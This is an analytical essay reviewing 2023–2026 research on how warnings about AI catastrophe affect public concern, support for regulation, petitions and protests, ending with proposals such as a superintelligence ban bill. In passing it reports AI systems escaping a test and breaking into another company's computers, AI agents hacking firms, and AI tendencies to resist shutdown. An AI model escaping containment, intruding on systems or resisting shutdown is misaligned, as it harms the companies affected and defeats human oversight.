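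Participants rated the risk on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). In the control group, 2% chose 7, compared with 9% of those who read the fear article. The fear article also cut the share who chose 1 to a third of the control group's. Readers found it less credible than the other articles, which probably weakened its effect. Other writing that makes AI sound more terrifying may also lose some of its effect because readers trust it less.

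Readers were also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Average support was highest among those who read the hope article, but the differences between them and the other two groups were small enough to be due to chance. Roniger linked the hope article's effect partly to its credibility and partly to readers' belief that regulation would work. People who felt more afraid were also more likely to support a regulator. So the articles may have led to similar support for different reasons, with some readers wanting a regulator because they were frightened and others because they had come to think one would help.

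According to the extended parallel process model, frightened people act only if they see a remedy, which suggests that the hope article should have been more effective than the fear article. It was not clearly more effective, but this is only weak evidence against the model because the experiment could have missed a modest difference. In the meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, fear appeals that assured people of a remedy were more effective than those that did not by 0.22 standard deviations. If the hope article had the same advantage, an experiment with about 300 readers per article would detect it roughly three times in four.

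The results for a pause were different, with fearful readers more likely to support one and hopeful readers less likely. This makes sense if the hope article suggested that capable people were already dealing with the problem. Someone who believes that may still want a regulator to provide oversight, but has less reason to want companies to stop work for six months. News of progress in cutting carbon emissions similarly lowered people's motivation to reduce their own.

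Like readers of the hope article, the frightened readers were more likely than the control group to say that they would look for more information and start a conversation about the risks in the next six months. They did not say that they wanted to avoid the subject. These were only intentions, and the effects were small, but they suggest that the article did not make most people stop following the news.

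### Why Roniger's results are hard to interpret

Roniger wrote one article of each kind, so any difference between the articles could have produced the results. If the hope article explained regulation more clearly, for instance, readers might have supported regulation for that reason rather than because they felt hopeful. Roniger acknowledged the problem and asked people what they had felt while reading, to separate the effect of emotion from that of other differences between the articles.

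Roniger assigned the articles at random but could not assign feelings or beliefs, so the explanations involving fear, hope and confidence in regulation depend on correlations between people's answers. People who have always wanted the government to control technology companies will probably say both that they support an AI regulator and that it would work. Their answers would create a correlation between confidence in regulation and support for it even if the articles affected neither. The finding that all three articles raised support is much firmer because it compares randomly assigned groups.

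Roniger has also urged caution about the results, saying that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. When researchers test many outcomes, some differences will look significant by chance. The results are also three years old. Roniger found that Republicans saw more risk from AI than Democrats did but supported regulating it less. By September 2026, liberals were much more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity, so the same articles might now affect each party differently.

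### How much do warnings raise concern?

Other studies confirm that people see more danger after a warning, though the size of the increase varies widely. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys in the United States and the Netherlands in 2023, with only 50 people in each. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after reading an article or watching a video, such as a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's fears. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did.

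These surveys had no control group that saw unrelated material, so it is hard to know how much of the increase came from the warning. People who answer a question, watch a frightening video and immediately get the same question again can easily guess how the researchers expect their answers to change. The Existential Risk Observatory, which wants the public to know more about these dangers, also did not measure how long the change lasted.

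*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a set of informal polls by the research group AI Impacts. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, then read one argument and estimated it again. The average rose by only about 1.3 percentage points. About 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the rest did not change it.

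One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling. It ranked third from bottom at raising estimates of the danger, ahead of two genuine arguments. AI Impacts calls the polls "small and scrappy" and warns that some of the changes may be random noise.

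The argument that experts are worried did worst, possibly because it cited a chance of extinction of about 5%, while participants' own average estimate beforehand was 24%. Someone who starts at 24% and learns that experts think 5% has good reason to worry less. Campaigners could also reduce worry by quoting expert estimates to people whose own estimates are higher.

In an early round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments below each argument. Of 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimate of the danger and seven raised it, although many said they found the main argument fairly compelling. This is a problem for anyone writing a hopeful article, because readers can take a passage about possible solutions as an argument that the danger is small.

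Counterarguments may be less reassuring when people also hear replies to them. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin then put objections to him for about 35 minutes. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), 89 people completed a survey both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction, or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

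| Study | People | What they saw or heard | Average change in estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | 500 | One article or video | +6.8 points |
| AI Impacts | About 500 | One short argument, without counterarguments | +1.3 points |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | A talk, a discussion and audience questions | +6.4 points |

At Harvard, newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, so a less interested audience might react quite differently. Soares also both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and about half of the roughly 180 people who attended did not complete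 both surveys.

Attendees answering the Harvard question were told to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded. Two attendees could therefore both answer 70% even if one believed that a treaty would bring the danger close to zero and the other believed that no treaty could help. The survey did not measure those beliefs. But although the matched group became more pessimistic about what would happen if nobody intervened, their support for reducing the risk did not fall. Afterwards, 96% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, up from 93%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

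Asking people whether they have changed their minds can produce much larger figures. Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot study in which people spent an average of about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But people can easily report a change they think the researcher hopes for, and nobody had recorded their opinions beforehand. In the AI Impacts poll, the share who gave a higher estimate was only a quarter as large, although the two studies used different material.

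Warnings raise concern, at least in the short term. The best evidence comes from experiments with control groups, including Roniger's and a much larger set by two political scientists in Zurich.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Natasha Lennard argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of this claim in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, most American and some British. One group read five news headlines about catastrophic dangers from AI, each with an opening line. Other groups read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

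In the first experiment, the headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by 0.28 on a five-point scale. The effect was almost the same in the third experiment (0.25), but the evidence was weaker on a ten-point scale. Ratings of present harms such as bias and misinformation, which should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from them, rose by 0.18 in the first experiment. They rose less in the third, and that rise was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests.

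One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this just missed significance after the same correction. When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with more people, ratings were 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. They concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction. All the groups still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

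These experiments answer one part of Lennard's objection, since worrying about extinction does not seem to make readers care less about deepfakes. But newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time, so extinction could still crowd out other subjects in the press and in legislatures, and a survey of readers would not detect that.

### Which warnings do people say would move them?

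Raising concern about a danger is different from getting people to act on it. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find out what would make people do things like sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three each about children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction, and tested them on 1,063 Americans on 20–21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four random messages and asked which was strongest and which was weakest. Extinction ranked last of the six topics.

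Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about extinction scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most groups, though they came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored better than those about extinction, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. An attack with such weapons could also be an AI catastrophe, so the result does not mean that people respond only to everyday problems. They may take a danger more seriously when they can picture how it would happen.

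This kind of test shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them works. Someone who always picks messages about jobs over messages about extinction might still be more willing to sign a petition after reading about extinction than after reading nothing. The test had no group that read nothing, and nobody had to sign a real petition.

Trippenbach and Scala also had a stake in the outcome. They work for the Seismic Foundation, which had already published research on mobilising people through their everyday worries, and they present the test as validating their argument against extinction messages. But they also want rules that would prevent catastrophes, so they had no obvious reason to hope that warnings about catastrophe would fail. In their own focus groups, people cared deeply about losing their jobs but rarely connected this with politics, and often thought it was up to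 them to retrain. This complicates the researchers' advice, because even the most compelling of the 18 messages could lead people to retrain instead of campaigning.

Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, reached a more encouraging conclusion about catastrophic risk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. The script started with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to catastrophe, and ended with six policies:

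- the Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks;
- AI companies must report worrying incidents;
- companies must be able to switch their systems off in a crisis;
- the United States restricts exports of AI chips more tightly;
- states may pass AI safety laws if Congress does not act;
- citizens get more say over data centres.

In the July groups, people supported the policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe, so campaigners for company testing may not need to convince anyone that AI could cause extinction.

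The July script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make a catastrophe believable. This worked fairly well with liberals but not with conservatives, perhaps for the same reason that the appeal to experts failed in the AI Impacts poll, or perhaps because conservatives distrusted these particular men. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident in which AI systems had escaped from a test and broken into another company's computers. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they no longer dismissed the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

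The August script also included an open acknowledgment that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it no longer contained an unconvincing claim that AI was making people dumber. Engagious gives no scores for either round, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was or how much of it came from the incident. Still, the explanation fits what Trippenbach and colleagues found in Google searches. Worldwide searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through several prominent warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. People who search for a subject don't necessarily support a law, but in both cases a real event got more of a response than a prediction.

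Making the danger more believable did not resolve people's doubts about the remedy. Some liberals in the August groups feared that companies would break the rules or that the government would enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy, so they were more comfortable with specific measures than with "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement rather than dismissing restraint as pointless.

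### Can a warning weaken belief in the remedy?

A frightening text about AI may make people doubt the measures meant to control it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that it "thinks", affects people's opinions. Among 718 Americans who read neutral explanations of AI with or without such language, it made little or no difference.

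Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic and other severe risks. They came to see AI's effect on society as more negative and became less confident that testing could make AI safe. Their answers about testing were about 37 times more likely if the packet had changed their confidence than if it had not. It was unclear whether the packet made them more afraid of humans losing control over AI. The packet compared AI to nuclear weapons, but it called for "immediate, proactive measures" and did not say that the situation was hopeless.

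This is the most direct evidence that a warning about AI can lower response efficacy, but people answered different questions about safety testing before and after reading, and everyone got the two sets in the same order. If the later questions invited more doubtful answers, confidence would seem to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. A comparison with the 718 other participants, who answered the same questions, could have shown whether this happened, but Hou and colleagues analysed the frightening packet on its own.

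Even if the result is right, people can lose faith in testing without despairing, and they might want a ban for that reason.

Confidence in international agreements might be especially important, since many people doubt that China would stop. Two small randomised experiments, with 39 and 40 Americans, tested exercises meant to increase support for cooperation on advanced AI. In one, participants considered whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent system, and most decided they would trust nobody. In the other, participants imagined being president and chose whether to order a military strike on China after a breakthrough in AI. Neither exercise had a significant effect on support for cooperation.

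With so few people, only a very large effect would have shown up. Support for cooperation was also high to begin with, as participants rated their preference for a joint international project over a race at 5.6 to 6.1 out of 7. But people who prefer cooperation may not choose it under pressure. In the imagined crisis, 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals ordered the strike, even though the two groups did not differ significantly in their attitudes to cooperation.

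### Regulation and a pause

The main evidence that messages can increase support for regulation is Roniger's experiment, in which all three articles increased it. The experiment does not show that a hopeful message works better than a frightening one. Messages may also add little support, because most Americans already favor safety rules.

Support for a pause or a ban has more room to grow than support for safety standards. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies, and included the case against regulation. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. Advocates of a ban therefore have more people to persuade than advocates of standards, and Roniger's results suggest that frightening people would help and reassuring them would not.

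That suggestion comes from a single experiment about a six-month pause, and the policies people now discuss are often much more drastic. A temporary pause does little harm if the danger turns out to be small, whereas a ban with no end date could delay new medicines for years. Before they accept such a ban, people may need to be more frightened or more confident that governments could enforce it. The experiment did not test support for a ban, so it cannot show which.

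### An experiment that would vary only solvability

An experiment could test the effects of hope and despair by giving everyone the same account of the danger and varying only what they read about the remedy, much as the job-loss study in UC Merced's summary varied only the date. One group would read evidence that inspectors could verify compliance with a treaty, which would test hope. A second would read that inspectors could not verify it, which would test despair, and a third would read nothing about inspection. Experts disagree enough about what is possible that researchers could quote real opinions on both sides.

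Hopeful readers might estimate a lower chance of extinction without thinking that AI itself is any less dangerous, because a treaty that could work does lower the overall chance. To avoid this confusion, researchers could borrow the Harvard wording and ask how great the danger would be if companies went unimpeded. They should then ask separately how well a treaty would work and whether governments would adopt it, before asking who supports one.

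The experiment would also need about 1,600 people in each group, more than Roniger had in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. If readers who thought inspection was impossible were less willing to support the treaty, that would be good evidence that despair weakens the demand for action. If they supported it just as strongly, that would suggest people can support a treaty without much belief that it can work.

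## What makes people believe action can work, and when do they take it?

People seem more likely to believe that something can be done about AI when they have a specific measure to support, know of past successes, hear the concern from people they trust and expect others to join in. The evidence for each of these factors is patchy, but there is much clearer evidence that few people who approve of a measure act on it. When researchers offered people a real petition about AI and automation, 43% said they would sign and about 3% did.

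### AI's place among people's worries

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things a person cares about. Someone can sincerely tell a pollster that AI needs strict rules but think about AI so rarely that it never affects her vote.

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Yet in this and other polls, around 60% said they were concerned about humans losing control of AI.

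AI's low rank may understate how much people care about its effects. In the same survey, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Someone who named unemployment as the most important problem may have been thinking partly of AI.

The survey also predates the warnings of September 2026 by more than a year, and AI may have risen among people's priorities since. The polls taken after the warnings don't show whether it has, because their questions were directly about AI. Most Americans told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority, but they could say so without ranking it above any other issue.

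How much the public cares about AI matters because legislators can safely ignore a majority that won't base its votes on the issue. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when the public cares little about a subject, elites and institutions mostly determine policy. They fear that this favours technology companies in AI policy.

### Offering people a real petition

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the petition experiment, which surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. The study was about how automation and AI would affect jobs and the economy, so the results may not hold for AI catastrophe.

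Participants read one of three statements by an invented politician, or no statement. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements. At the end of the survey, they could follow a link to sign.

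| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Balanced | 4 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No significant change |

The balanced statement increased support for intervention but made people less willing to sign anything. The pessimistic statement increased support for intervention the most, but didn't detectably increase willingness to sign. A message can therefore change what people want from politicians without making them more willing to ask for it.

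The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign, so Battiston and colleagues' conclusion that politicising AI reduces mobilisation is too broad. They explain the reduction by arguing that the statements weakened people's existing views instead of hardening them. People who had no clear opinion beforehand accounted for the overall fall in willingness. Some optimists switched to the balanced petition or decided to sign nothing. They think this helps explain why parties avoid the subject, since the public is moderate and nobody knows who will gain or lose from AI in the long run.

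Another possibility is that people felt less need to sign once a politician had promised to deal with the problem. But the pessimistic statement contained a promise too, so this explanation holds only if its gloomier forecast cancelled out the reassurance. The invented politician also had no party, so the experiment can't show what happens when voters associate an AI proposal with a party they dislike.

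Only about one in fourteen of the people who said they would sign did so. Battiston and colleagues could not match the signatures to the statements people had read, so they don't know whether any statement affected whether people signed. The polling company also made them put the link at the end of the survey, when many participants probably just wanted to finish. A campaign that asked people at a better moment might get a larger share to sign.

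Battiston and colleagues calculate that even a 3% signing rate would produce 6.8 million signatures in the United States, if a campaign could put the petition in front of every adult. The balanced petition drew 52% of signatures and the pessimistic one 36%. That is a bad sign for campaigners who want a ban, though people might support more drastic demands in a petition about extinction than in one about jobs.

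About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again. Half said they had become or would become politically active on the subject, mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues. The statements no longer had a measurable effect on which policies people wanted.

### Why supporters leave it to others

Someone who is sure that a treaty would work may still do nothing to bring it about. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A treaty that prevents a catastrophe protects everybody, including people who never campaigned for it. Each person therefore does best by letting the others campaign. If they all reason this way, nobody campaigns, even though they all want the treaty. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

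The invented campaign from the discussion of fatalism shows how weak the selfish motive is. Its 100,000 participants together reduced the chance of extinction by one in 5,000, or one in 500 million each. For a woman who expects to live another 40 years, that adds about two and a half seconds to her life on average, and she has to give up a Saturday. But the same reduction applies to eight billion people, which is why her share of the effect came to 16 lives. Olson's argument therefore explains why people who consider only themselves stay at home, but it explains less about anyone who cares about her children or strangers.

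Olson thought that small groups overcome the problem more easily, because each member gets a larger share of the benefit. Large groups often need to offer members something that free riders don't get, as a trade union does when it provides insurance. Campaigns against AI can offer company, a sense of purpose and sometimes food. *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (Evans, 2026) describes a speaker in London who promised the marchers a hot meal.

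Free riders, who leave action to others, may still believe it can work, so a small turnout is poor evidence that the public has despaired. Those who stay away could equally be hopeful but too busy to take part.

People may also keep quiet because they wrongly think that few others agree with them, a mistake psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. If most people in an office worry about AI but nobody mentions it, each may take the others' silence for indifference and say nothing. Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber found in 2022 that 66% to 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, but on average people guessed that only 37% to 43% did. If people make the same mistake about AI, publicizing polls that show majority support for regulation could encourage some of them to speak up.

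Battiston and colleagues found a hint that such expectations matter. In the second survey, people expected the optimistic petition to get far fewer signatures than the others, even if they had chosen it themselves. This may be why the optimistic statement did not persuade optimists to sign it.

But expecting a crowd can also keep people away. In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Davide Cantoni and colleagues surveyed students in Hong Kong before an annual pro-democracy march and told some of them how many other students planned to go. Those who learned that more were going than they had thought became less likely to go, as Olson would have predicted. Perhaps news of a crowd encourages people who fear that a protest will fail embarrassingly, but discourages those who feel it will succeed without them. Protests about AI are small enough that the first effect may matter more for now.

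### Who turned out in 2026

PauseAI (2026), a group that wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI, called the London march of 28 February the largest ever protest specifically about AI and put attendance at "more than 300". Evans, who seems to describe the same march, saw 100 people at the opening rally. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands". The figure of about 300 is the most believable, since the organisers had reason to give a higher one. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a Venezuelan newspaper report, gives more than 300 for a later march.

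Several protests followed the September warnings. About two dozen people gathered outside a technology conference nine days after Jacob Coxon resigned (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). An October walkout took place in 50 American cities and college campuses, but the San Francisco protest again drew only about two dozen people (KQED, 2026, *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*). The latest march, on 5 December, drew hundreds (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*).

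| Date in 2026 | Place | Approximate turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | 300 | PauseAI |
| 17 September | San Francisco | Two dozen | Torrez |
| 20 October | San Francisco, one of 50 sites | Two dozen | KQED |
| 21 November | London | 1,000 | CiudadCCS, Mills |
| 5 December | London | Hundreds | Mills |

As a share of the national population, even the November march was only about a two-hundredth the size of the 1982 antinuclear march in New York. But by 1982 campaigners had been protesting against nuclear weapons for decades, whereas PauseAI's British branch held its first protest, with two people, in 2023.

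The London marches more than tripled in size between February and November, doubling about every five months. *One year of PauseAI UK*, an essay on the group's progress, describes a scenario in which protests double every seven months until a million people march on Westminster and the prime minister opens negotiations on a global pause. Starting from 1,000 people, that would take nearly six years. One reader objected that, by some forecasts, AI will outperform top human experts by February 2029. By then, a march that doubled every seven months would have about 15,000 people. Two marches are too few to establish a growth rate, and the December march, run by different organisers, was smaller.

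Many of the marchers came for reasons other than the risk of extinction. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organisation, told the February crowd that they had different concerns, including labour, art and democracy, but had all concluded that AI should slow down. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes this variety as both a challenge and an opportunity. The variety makes the crowd bigger, but politicians may find it harder to tell what the crowd wants. One participant complained in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* that the march had mostly been about disliking billionaires, and said they would regret going if journalists reported it that way.

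### What brought in new supporters

Far more people signed up to PauseAI's British branch than joined its march. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands signed up within days of the September warnings. The branch's director, Joseph Miller, credited the growth to Coxon, who had told the world what AI researchers believed, so that "suddenly the message clicks". The November march in London drew at most a twentieth as many people as had signed up, though many of those who signed up may live far away.

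This is the best sign that trusted people can move others to act, but it is weak evidence. Foot says the surge was also caused by news that AI agents had been breaking into companies' computers. The signatories of the 2023 statement were more eminent than Coxon, yet Trippenbach and colleagues found little sign that the statement had increased public interest in regulation. Perhaps people found Coxon more convincing because he had given up his job. If so, the messenger's sacrifice may matter more than his rank, which would fit how poorly conservative focus groups responded to quotations from the heads of AI companies.

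The evidence that naming a specific measure helps is indirect. In experiments, fear appeals worked better when they included a remedy, and in Engagious's focus groups, some conservatives preferred particular rules to regulation in general. Neither the experiments nor the focus groups compared people who had a bill to support with people who had none. A campaign could test this cheaply by naming a bill in a random half of its emails and comparing how many recipients in each half contacted a legislator.

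Past successes can make a measure seem achievable. One demonstrator in London compared a worldwide ban on superintelligence to the ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The CFC ban is good evidence that countries can agree to give up a profitable product. But manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals, and no country expected CFCs to bring military dominance. Good news can also weaken people's motivation, as good news about carbon emissions did.

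Miller expects humanity to survive, but only because he thinks people will realise the danger and stop, so his optimism gives him no reason to relax.

### Why do people fight data centres?

*Down with AI doom* (Devlin, 2026) reports a King's College London survey in which 70% of respondents felt it would be difficult or impossible for them to avoid AI. Devlin thinks people have more power when they act together, and points to lawsuits over copyright, marches against data centres, and tens of thousands of letters to British members of parliament about access to private data. The letters show that people contact legislators about technology in large numbers, but they were about privacy, not catastrophe.

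Data centres, the buildings full of chips that train and run AI, have met the most effective resistance. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that companies cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of 2026 amid local opposition. Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley described public pushback as an emerging "binding constraint" on the industry. Some cancellations had other causes, since companies also drop projects when they can't get enough electricity or money.

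At first, this seems to support the view that people act when they think action will work. A resident who opposes a data centre has a simple demand, which is that it be refused. A local council often makes the decision, its members need her vote, and she can speak at its meeting. She may also have read that another town stopped one. Someone who wants a treaty on AI has to influence several governments, and perhaps none of them is listening.

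However, the resident also has more to lose. A data centre may raise her electricity bill or use her town's water, and those harms are close and easy to imagine. Olson's theory offers a third explanation. A few thousand neighbours share the benefit of stopping the project, so each has more reason to help, and they will notice whether she turns up. All three explanations predict strong local opposition, so the cancellations don't show which is right.

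Worries about work suggest that the threat of personal harm isn't enough to make people seek political action. Few harms are more personal than losing a job, but people in the Seismic Foundation's focus groups rarely treated it as a political problem. No council votes on whether an employer may replace its staff with AI, so people have no such vote to influence. This lends some support to the idea that people act when they believe action can work, though many may simply have thought their jobs were safe for now.

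Researchers could test it better where a national government takes planning decisions away from local councils. Noise and water use would stay the same, but residents would lose their influence. If opposition collapsed, that would suggest people had been acting because they thought they could win. Researchers could also check whether people become more active after a nearby town defeats a project.

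Even if confidence explains these protests, it may not carry over to preventing an AI catastrophe. A company that loses one site can build elsewhere, and a resident who has saved her water supply may have no interest in an AI treaty. Some campaigners are trying to join the two causes. Outside OpenAI's office in October, protesters who wanted a freeze on AI development carried signs that read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

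### What campaigners and legislators have asked for

Most of the 2026 protests asked for some kind of pause, but they directed the demand at different people. In February, PauseAI wanted the heads of AI companies to support one publicly. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) reports that the coalition behind the march also wanted the British government to set up citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out the assemblies' decisions. By November, PauseAI's British branch was demanding an international treaty to pause the training of the most advanced models.

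Irreplaceable organised the October walkout in the United States. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and trade unions had launched the group in August. It wanted a freeze on AI so that the public and Congress could set rules. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists nurses, environmentalists and the Women's March among its partners, and quotes Evan Hubinger's warning about extinction.

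The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, not just a pause. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed the statement, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and figures as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

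Unlike the 2023 statement, this one proposed a specific measure. But it didn't specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how much public support would be enough. Scientists might struggle to agree on the safety of a system that nobody was allowed to build, although they could learn a lot from less capable ones. Critics also raised the problem of competition from Chinese rivals.

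The most detailed proposal so far is the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. By the sponsors' own summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would:

- ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence;
- pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had rules and a review process in place;
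- have the department monitor the most advanced systems and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown;
- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison, and dissolve companies that break the law;
- commit the United States to seeking a ban in every other country.

The ban would be permanent (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*), whereas the 2025 statement left room to lift it. Several employees of AI companies support the bill. One, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, thinks the most likely outcome of the present course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Scholz is very pessimistic but not fatalistic.

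One problem with the bill is its definition of superintelligence. According to the sponsors' summary, a system counts if it can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Companies and regulators could argue for years over whether existing models already qualify. Researchers also have no reliable way to remove a tendency to resist shutdown, so the department might have to choose between banning most advanced systems and approving ones it could not be sure about.

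President Trump objects that slowing down would let China pull ahead, and this objection applies especially strongly to the bill. An American law can't stop Chinese companies, and the bill only instructs the government to seek agreements and use tools such as export controls. Supporters can reply that an American ban would make an agreement easier to reach, because China would have less reason to race. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, that is possible only if China's leaders fear a catastrophe enough and can check that the Americans have stopped.

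The bill is also unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on far milder rules, according to Cappelletti. Because it comes from the left of the Democratic Party, it could make Republican voters associate a ban with their opponents just as the parties increasingly disagree about the danger. Another Democrat, Senator Chris Van Hollen, asked in September for the more modest step of slowing development until there are rules, with mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams. Likely voters prefer safety standards to a ban by a wide margin.

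Someone who believes that superintelligence would kill everyone may think testing is not enough and see a ban as the only measure worth supporting. But if Congress rejects the ban, some supporters may conclude that no law can pass, just as many nuclear freeze campaigners lost faith after 1982. Passing a weaker law would give them a success to point to, but it might also convince other people that the government had dealt with the danger.
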